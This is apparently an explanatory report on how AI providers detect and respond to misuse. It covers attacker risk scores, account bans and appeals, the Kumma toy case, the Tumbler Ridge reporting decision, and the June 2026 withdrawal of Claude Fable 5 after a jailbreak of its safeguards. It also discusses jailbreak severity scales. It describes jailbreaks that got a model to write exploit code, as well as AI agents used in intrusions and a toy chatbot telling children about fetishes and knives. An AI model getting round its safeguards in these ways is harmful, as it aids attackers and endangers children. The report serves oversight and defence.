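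For each account, Guru and colleagues summarized the activity and matched the methods in it to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these components because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malicious software but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

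Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832, or 67.3%, used AI to make offensive tools such as malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one system to another inside a network they had broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts.

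The number of methods an attacker used was a much weaker guide to risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. It stood out because its agent linked the steps of an attack with little human help. A detector that counts suspicious techniques could therefore rank a dangerous operation below a less dangerous one.

The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to an increase in requests for help inside networks. For example, searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) fell by 8.6%. This evidence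 comes from the same banned accounts, so a change in detection could have affected it too.

Better detection alone could produce the whole rise, even if the attackers didn't change. For example, there might be 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year. If the provider catches 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in the first half, 33% of those caught are higher-risk. If it catches 200 low-risk and 255 higher-risk attackers in the second half, the share rises to 56%.

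The provider's sample would look identical if there were 5,000 attackers of each kind and it still caught the same numbers, but it would have missed more than 9,000 people in each half instead of several hundred. Nobody can tell from the study which case is true, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught.

Requiring detail may distort the sample further, because people who used Claude briefly, spread their work over many accounts or had contracts that limited storage probably left less to analyse. The risk scores are also based partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so an attacker whose methods the classifiers were poor at recognising might have received too low a score even after being caught.

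The September report has a similar problem. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing what the models will do for attackers. The safeguards may well have driven attackers to weaker models, but Anthropic would report the same finding if it had failed to detect some attackers using Fable.

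## Choosing what to do about an account

Once a provider suspects an account, its options range from refusing a single reply to calling the police. A stronger response can prevent more harm, but it also does more damage if the suspicion is wrong. The choice therefore depends on how good the evidence is and how fast the harm is growing.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out an early version of this range. It draws on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents and describes five types of response: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. It is mainly about models that turn out to be dangerous after release, so several of the restrictions apply to everyone. Providers now use many of the same tools against single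 accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues also wanted developers to put these measures into their contracts, so that customers would expect them. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow down, limit, suspend or terminate their access. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company weighs the severity of a violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations. Neither company publishes exactly how much evidence it needs for each step, so the evidence column below is a judgement about what a careful provider would want.

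| Response | Evidence needed | Speed | Who else it may hurt | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or delay one reply | One suspicious request | Immediate | Anyone waiting for the agent's work | Yes |
| Warn the customer | Repeated suspicious requests | Hours or days, until someone reads it | Almost nobody | Yes, but an attacker now knows about the suspicion |
| Limit speed or features | A suspicious pattern | Immediate | The customer's honest users | Yes |
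| Demand identification | Doubt about who holds the account | Minutes to days | People with good reasons to stay anonymous | Access returns, but the provider or its contractor has the documents |
| Suspend an API key | Signs of theft or misuse | Immediate | Users of every product that relies on the key | Yes, with a new key |
| Close an account | Confirmed serious or repeated violations | Immediate | All the customer's users | Usually, after an appeal |
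| Close all linked accounts | The same, plus proof that one party controls them | Days, if the links are hard to find | Owners of wrongly linked accounts | Usually, one account at a time |
| Inform victims or other providers | Good evidence of an attack and its target | Hours or days | A customer wrongly named to other companies | No, only a correction is possible |
| Inform the police | Evidence of a crime or a credible threat | Hours or days | A wrongly suspected person and their family | No |

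### Mild responses

A refusal is the easiest response to justify because it affects one reply and involves no accusation against the user. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. A block cannot be proof of a violation when the company deliberately blocks some harmless requests, as it did with Fable 5.

Anthropic can also change Claude's reply instead of refusing the request. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer. An agent can then continue with the harmless part of its task. But if nobody tells the operator about the steering, it has the same drawback as Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

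OpenAI sometimes holds back a reply while it runs more checks. The user gets the reply late if it passes and sees none of it if it fails. This avoids the problem of a classifier cutting off a harmful reply after the user has read the beginning.

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI's automated systems rate the risk of each request. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high rating gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. A week would give the software firm behind the furniture chain's assistant time to find the user responsible. An attacker could also use that week to keep trying, though OpenAI could keep refusing individual requests.

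Anthropic warns API customers based on the level of violations across their whole account. It doesn't explain whether "level" means the number of violations or their share of the traffic. If it is the number, a firm that serves 300 shops will get a warning sooner than one that serves three, even if its users behave no worse. If it is the share, one dangerous user could go unnoticed among the customers of 300 shops.

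Limiting how many requests an account can send per hour affects agents more than people. An agent might finish a 200-request task in minutes, but with a cap of 60 requests an hour it would need more than three hours, which is long enough for a human reviewer to look at the task.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit, making its customers' agents far more useful. Some people then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it identifies the culprits. The restored limit seriously disadvantages honest customers. A provider that knows which accounts are responsible can avoid this by limiting only those accounts.

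A provider can also stop an agent from browsing the web or using other tools but still let it write text. It can do this even when the tools are on the customer's computer, because the model chooses which tool to use.

Identity checks work partly by deterring people who don't want to give their names. OpenAI may disable an account until its holder completes a required identity or age check. A fraudster may then abandon the account, which ends the misuse without anyone having to prove it, but an honest user who values anonymity may leave too.

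### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Suppose the furniture chain's assistant is refunding 500 customers for a cancelled delivery. It pays each customer, then marks the order as refunded. The provider suspends the API key just after the assistant has paid customer 301 but before it has marked the order, so the software receives an error and stops. The remaining 199 customers haven't been refunded, and if someone restarts the job from the order records, customer 301 will be paid twice.

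A developer can prevent the double payment by having the software check with the payment company before it repeats a step. The provider can't easily tell which of its customers have done this, so it has to assume that a sudden stop will sometimes cause problems like this.

The danger is greater when an agent controls machinery. Anthropic's policy requires equipment that could injure someone to stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the company's services. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits on things like speed and temperature, whatever the model outputs. The policy has no rules this specific for agents that only use software. It just makes customers responsible for what those agents do. A customer whose agent edits a live database would likewise be wise to make sure the database still works after any interrupted step.

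O'Brien and colleagues suggested that developers arrange replacements, such as a less capable model or a human operator, in advance for safety-critical customers. The provider would also need to identify those customers beforehand, since it won't have time during an emergency.

If the evidence is doubtful, a delay is usually the safest way to interrupt an agent. The agent waits between two steps, its files stay unchanged, and the job continues if a check finds nothing wrong. At PocketOS, an emailed warning would have arrived too late, but a pause before the deletion command reached Cursor could have saved the company's data if the person or system checking the command understood what it would do.

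A warning is better than a suspension when harm builds slowly and the customer is probably honest. For example, a business whose agent sends guilt-laden messages to people who want to cancel can correct the agent's instructions the same day, while a suspension would also stop the agent's useful work. An extortionist, however, could use the time after a warning to copy more files or move to another model. The provider should stop an extortionist's agent immediately, even mid-task, because every further step hurts someone else.

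### Suspending and closing accounts

O'Brien and colleagues recommended automatic restrictions for failures that spread quickly and human decisions for cases that need careful thought. A temporary suspension allows both, because software can stop the account at once and a person can decide later whether to close it.

OpenAI responds to suspicious cybersecurity activity with restrictions that last seven days unless the customer persuades the company to lift them sooner. It restricts a single end user only after a human review and warnings. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members then lose access to the organisation even if their own accounts are in good standing, but any of them can ask for a review.

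A stolen account or API key calls for different treatment, because the account holder is a victim. OpenAI separates security restrictions from suspensions for breaking its rules, and tells owners to change their passwords and replace any exposed API keys. A provider has to be confident that the thief doesn't have the owner's other keys before it suspends only the stolen one.

Closing an account does little to stop a user who has another one. OpenAI may therefore ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a different account, and forbids anyone else from giving them access.

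Each link between accounts is another chance to make a mistake. If a provider is 90% sure of each link and closes ten linked accounts, it should expect one of them to belong to somebody else. A shared payment card might justify closing an account straight away, while a shared VPN exit point would justify only a closer look.

An account holder who believes the provider has made a mistake needs to know what the accusation is in order to answer it. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer in Kazakhstan described losing API access on 30 March 2026 without a warning or a named violation. OpenAI rejected the developer's appeal within a day and ruled out another. This is only the developer's account, and it may leave something out. A provider has some reason to be vague with attackers, who could use the details to avoid detection next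 time, but it could at least name the rule without revealing how it detected the violation.

### The Kumma teddy bear

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of four AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the toys would talk in depth about sex or suggest where a child could find matches or knives.

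Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had the weakest safeguards. By default it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it explained sexual fetishes to the testers and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Its owner could also choose a model from another company, Mistral, whose replies OpenAI could not control. With that model, the bear gave tips on finding knives and pills and step-by-step instructions for lighting matches.

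OpenAI suspended FoloToy soon after the report came out. It confirmed to PIRG that the developer had violated its policies, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. FoloToy took all its toys off sale and promised a safety audit.

OpenAI acted on a harm that outsiders had found by buying the toy and talking to it. Every reply from GPT-4o had passed through OpenAI's API, but there is no public evidence that the company's monitoring had detected a problem. The testers knew they were talking to a toy for small children, while OpenAI would have had to work that out from the toy's instructions or ask FoloToy. A classifier based only on the words might have let a conversation about fetishes through, because such a conversation may be acceptable between an adult and a chatbot.

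FoloToy's account carried the conversations of every child whose bear used GPT-4o, so when OpenAI suspended it, children whose conversations had been harmless were cut off too. The suspension was reasonable because the fault was in the product and those children only lost a toy's ability to talk. Blocking a single end user would have been useless, since it would have cut off PIRG's testers and left every other bear unchanged.

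The suspension covered only OpenAI's models. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website soon offered the bear again with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy's halt on sales had protected new buyers from all the models, but the company ended it after what it called a full week of review and testing.

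It is unclear whether OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's access. Later that month, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the choices on Kumma's web portal and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). Neither company replied to his questions. But in an article on PIRG's March 2026 follow-up study, Futurism reported that OpenAI had told PIRG the access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. If OpenAI was right, FoloToy was either advertising a model it couldn't use or reaching it through somebody else's account.

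PIRG also tested how easily a developer could sign up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built an imitation AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. A suspended toymaker could probably return just as quickly under a new name.

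Before restoring a toymaker's access, a provider could repeat the conversations that caused the suspension. This would take a few hours and provide better evidence than the toymaker's own audit.

### How many bans are mistaken

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. Reversals were 3.3% of appeals and about 0.1% of bans, but neither percentage is an error rate.

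Only 3.6% of the bans led to an appeal, and the people who appealed probably weren't typical. Someone who used software to open 500 fake accounts is unlikely to appeal any of those bans, so bans overall look more accurate than the ones that affect real customers. An innocent person with a free account may switch to another company instead of appealing. About 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans would have been mistaken if appealed bans were typical of all bans, but only 1,700 if every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal. Even the higher figure could be too low, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may wrongly reject some.

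Besides harmful use, the bans cover breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and accounts opened in countries it doesn't serve, and Anthropic doesn't publish separate totals for these. It also doesn't separate consumers from API customers, so readers can't tell from the figures how often it has wrongly stopped a business's agents. Banning a software firm counts as one ban, even if 300 shops depend on the account.

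Figures for other periods show a sudden change. They cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
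| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase. Bans could have grown because of more misuse, better detection or a few large networks of fake accounts. Reversals may have grown because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or because its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes. If the appealed bans of early 2026 were typical of all bans in that period, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken, though that estimate is almost certainly too high if most of the new bans hit fake accounts. Even so, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and those bans had cut off a lot of people and businesses.

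Appeals also don't reveal mistakes that a company corrects by itself. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, records that a fault wrongly suspended some users on 5 June 2026. OpenAI had restored their accounts by that evening, about five hours after it identified the problem. Codex was among the affected products, so some suspensions may have stopped agents mid-task.

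### Warning victims and other providers

Closing an attacker's account doesn't remove the attacker from a network the agent has already entered. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had apparently passed their access to other teams. Only the hacked organisations could lock those teams out, so Anthropic may have helped more by warning the organisations than by banning the accounts.

A provider can often warn a victim on less evidence than it needs to close an account, because a wrong warning takes a few hours of a security team's time and the provider need not name the customer it suspects. The provider does need to choose the channel carefully, since an attacker who reads a victim's email would also read a warning sent there. GTG-20006, for example, copied whole mailboxes from its victims.

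Individual victims are harder to reach. Anthropic probably had no contact details for most of the people who used the fake dating apps, because they were the apps' customers. OpenAI couldn't reach the parents who needed a warning about Kumma, because they were FoloToy's customers, but they could still learn of the problem from press coverage of PIRG's report.

Telling another provider about an account requires stronger evidence, because that provider may close the customer's account because of the report. In both of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical emergencies, the developer also informed government agencies and industry partners. A description of the attack method is usually enough for other companies to look for it, so a provider can withhold the customer's name until a person has confirmed the misuse.

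### Telling the police

Providers routinely report images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Software had matched 12,614 of them to images already known to be abusive. The image itself is the evidence in these cases, whereas a report about possible violence requires the company to predict what someone will do.

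OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school. She died by suicide afterwards.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to report it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a report. After the police released the shooter's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users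 had missed. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Canada's federal police only after the attack.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some of them wanted to contact the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it.

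The argument for reporting more cases to the police is that a ban doesn't change what a person intends to do, and the provider can no longer see what they are doing unless it finds their next account. The police can also check things a provider can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or whether a school has already complained. An unnecessary police visit is also much less serious than failing to prevent a killing.

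OpenAI argues that the threshold should be high because too many reports would also do harm. It told the Globe and Mail that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person. People also write about violence in fiction, or because they are frightened or angry, and some might stop asking for help if they thought the company would report them. A mistaken report could leave an innocent person with a police record.

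Deciding which banned accounts to report to the police is hard because reporting fewer of them reduces needless inquiries but can miss attackers. Suppose a provider bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports them all, the police will look into 19,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. If expert reviewers can narrow the list to 500 and keep eight of the ten, there will be 492 needless inquiries and two missed attackers. Whether 492 is too many depends largely on what the police do with a report. Checking existing records would do the person little harm, but sending armed officers to their door could be dangerous.

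OpenAI has since moved towards reporting more. Its criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, method and timing of an attack, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before her letter, but she doesn't mention the company re-examining accounts it had closed under the old ones. A provider that lowers its threshold for reporting could go back to its most serious old cases if it still has the records.

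Providers can also contact people other than the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it sees signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Both depend on someone setting them up beforehand.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). But in court, OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to report the shooter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 7 December the company asked federal courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

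OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This supports its claim that the model didn't simply go along with her. But 1,800 refusals to one person are also a pattern a monitoring system should notice, and it isn't clear how many came before the ban and how many came on the second account. The conversations may settle this. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province, but a judge has since rejected the company's request to keep them entirely sealed.

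Van Rootselaar used a consumer account, so OpenAI dealt with her directly. If she had used another company's chatbot or agent that ran on OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have known her only by a hashed code. It would have had to ask that company who she was, or tell the police which company to ask. Either would have taken time, and when a threat is imminent there might not be enough.

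## Withdrawing a whole model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone at once. O'Brien and colleagues put a full shutdown last on their list of responses. Unlike most of the others, it stops attackers the provider hasn't detected, but it also cuts off every honest user. The one large case so far is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, under an order from the US government. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a company to take a generally available model offline.

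### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday, according to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

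Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the following day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

A formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm. It used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

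The order itself did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its identity checks covered only some users, and a foreign passport would not have shown that a user was barred, because the rule exempted lawful residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Agents make such a check even harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that the controls could extend to people who use a model indirectly through automated systems. If the furniture chain's assistant had run on Fable 5, Anthropic might have needed to know the nationality of every shopper who wrote to it.

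Better checks might not have kept Fable 5 running. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal.

Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

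### What happened to running agents

Software that called Fable 5 after the cut-off received an error and a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8. Unlike a refusal, the error would show up in customers' ordinary error monitoring. But software set to switch models after a refusal would not necessarily switch after an error.

Companies that had built agents on Fable 5 handled its withdrawal differently. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from a company that hosts software projects, people who selected Fable 5 for GitLab's coding agents got errors until engineers removed the model. Those users then had to choose another model by hand. Notion, which makes workplace software, switched customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The substitution lasted from 13 June to 1 July, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

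Cosmic, which sells website management software, also moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 and claims that none stopped working. Its promotional account, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, adds that the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless a customer switched them back. Some agents may therefore have kept using the weaker model long after the suspension ended because their operators didn't know anything had changed.

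None of these notices mentions a job left half finished by the cut-off, like the furniture chain's interrupted refunds, though a status notice wouldn't normally record one. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that could call the suspended models, record what replaced them, and check whether their own rules and promises to customers allowed the substitute. For instance, a bank that had tested its agent only with Fable 5 might not want it to switch to another model overnight.

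### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying model's full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

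Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing unusual. In its own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the work Amazon reported. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

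Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the research. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos. The letter argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. It had more than 40 signatories within two days of the order.

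If Anthropic's comparison is right, the shutdown did not stop attackers from finding these particular flaws, because they could have used GPT-5.5 or a downloaded copy of Kimi. Noqta (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, on 12 June, the same day as the order.

However, the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found, and the government was worried about harder ones. The bypass would be dangerous if it worked on flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find, however ordinary Amazon's examples were, so testers would have to try it on those. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5 and allowed only routine defensive work, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind. It also gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether Kimi found the flaws as reliably as Fable 5 did. Axios reports that the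 government ran its own tests but doesn't give the results.

Anthropic also made a broader objection in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. The government had not treated all models alike. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. That model was still publicly available in June.

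An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos set. That is a coherent reason to treat a bypass of Fable 5 more seriously than the same bypass of GPT-5.5, and could justify a short pause while testers tried harder flaws. But it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already worked with fewer safeguards and had little to gain from a bypass.

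Some critics doubted the government's motives. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls while being openly hostile to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The repair

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, judged the first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes, the official said.

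On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense because the government could decide who used Mythos 5, whereas it had to rely on the classifiers for a model open to the public.

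The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms the next day and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon after.

Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, but had not changed the model. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI found the first fixes inadequate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

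According to Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, can find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so a user whose request is blocked might still get the same answer. The new classifier prevents harm only if someone uses the technique to look for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. If Anthropic was right that the bypass didn't let users find such flaws, the classifier does little to prevent harm.

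The repair had a drawback for programmers. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, warned Vercel's customers that routine coding and debugging might trigger the classifiers, and advised them to set up a fallback model. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

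### Rating a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos models. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

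An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. The assessor can then raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but can't lower it. The last column of this table applies the criteria to the June bypass, using what Anthropic and others have made public.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities they can't get from existing tools, including weaker models | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, but possibly high if it also works on harder flaws |
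| Breadth | It works on many targets or types of attack | Above zero, because it revealed several flaws, though Anthropic calls it narrow |
| Ease of use | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Unclear, because Anthropic called the bypass simple but it produced only one demonstration of an exploit |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain it | Unclear, because Amazon reported it privately but several other companies had reportedly got past the safeguards too |

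A bypass that scores zero for capability gain rates CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would get that rating. If the government was right, it could rate much higher. Using the scale in June would have made clear that the missing evidence was a test on harder flaws, though it would not have settled the argument.

The rating also depends on when someone makes it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have rated highly, because Anthropic assumes in the example that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but a provider has to re-rate old findings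 as its own model and its competitors' models change.

CNAS proposes similar criteria but adds one that Anthropic's draft lacks. This criterion, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. An agent may need hundreds of replies to break into a network, so a technique that works only once is of limited use to it.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response that matches the risk, ranging from a repair, to limiting access to verified users, to a public shutdown. In June, the comparison with weaker models would then have come before the shutdown instead of after it. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a low score, would also not have done the scoring.

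Developers still largely decide how to respond to such reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that they listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these companies. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it has promised to notify the government of significant ones. But it committed to immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class, and it published its severity scale as an early draft that it expected to revise.

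### When a provider can pull a model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in under five hours because Anthropic or its partners controlled the computers that ran the model. Companies that passed requests on to Anthropic then had to update their own products. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), requests through Netlify, a web hosting company, were still failing the next morning. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know whether the model would return.

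A shutdown can't undo what users have already done. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between 9 and 12 June still knew about the flaw afterwards. People who used the model for work unrelated to security also lost it for almost three weeks.

Anthropic and the government had less drastic options. They could have limited Fable 5 to approved organisations from the start, as they did with Mythos 5 two weeks later. Anthropic could also have temporarily blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests, as it had done with biology requests at launch. A determined attacker might have got around this block, but writers, accountants and most programmers could have kept using the model, and nobody would have had to check users' nationality.

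The government's legal power to order such a shutdown is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. Users of a hosted model receive its replies, but not its weights or source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

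The order still affected other companies. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government preview before their general release in July.

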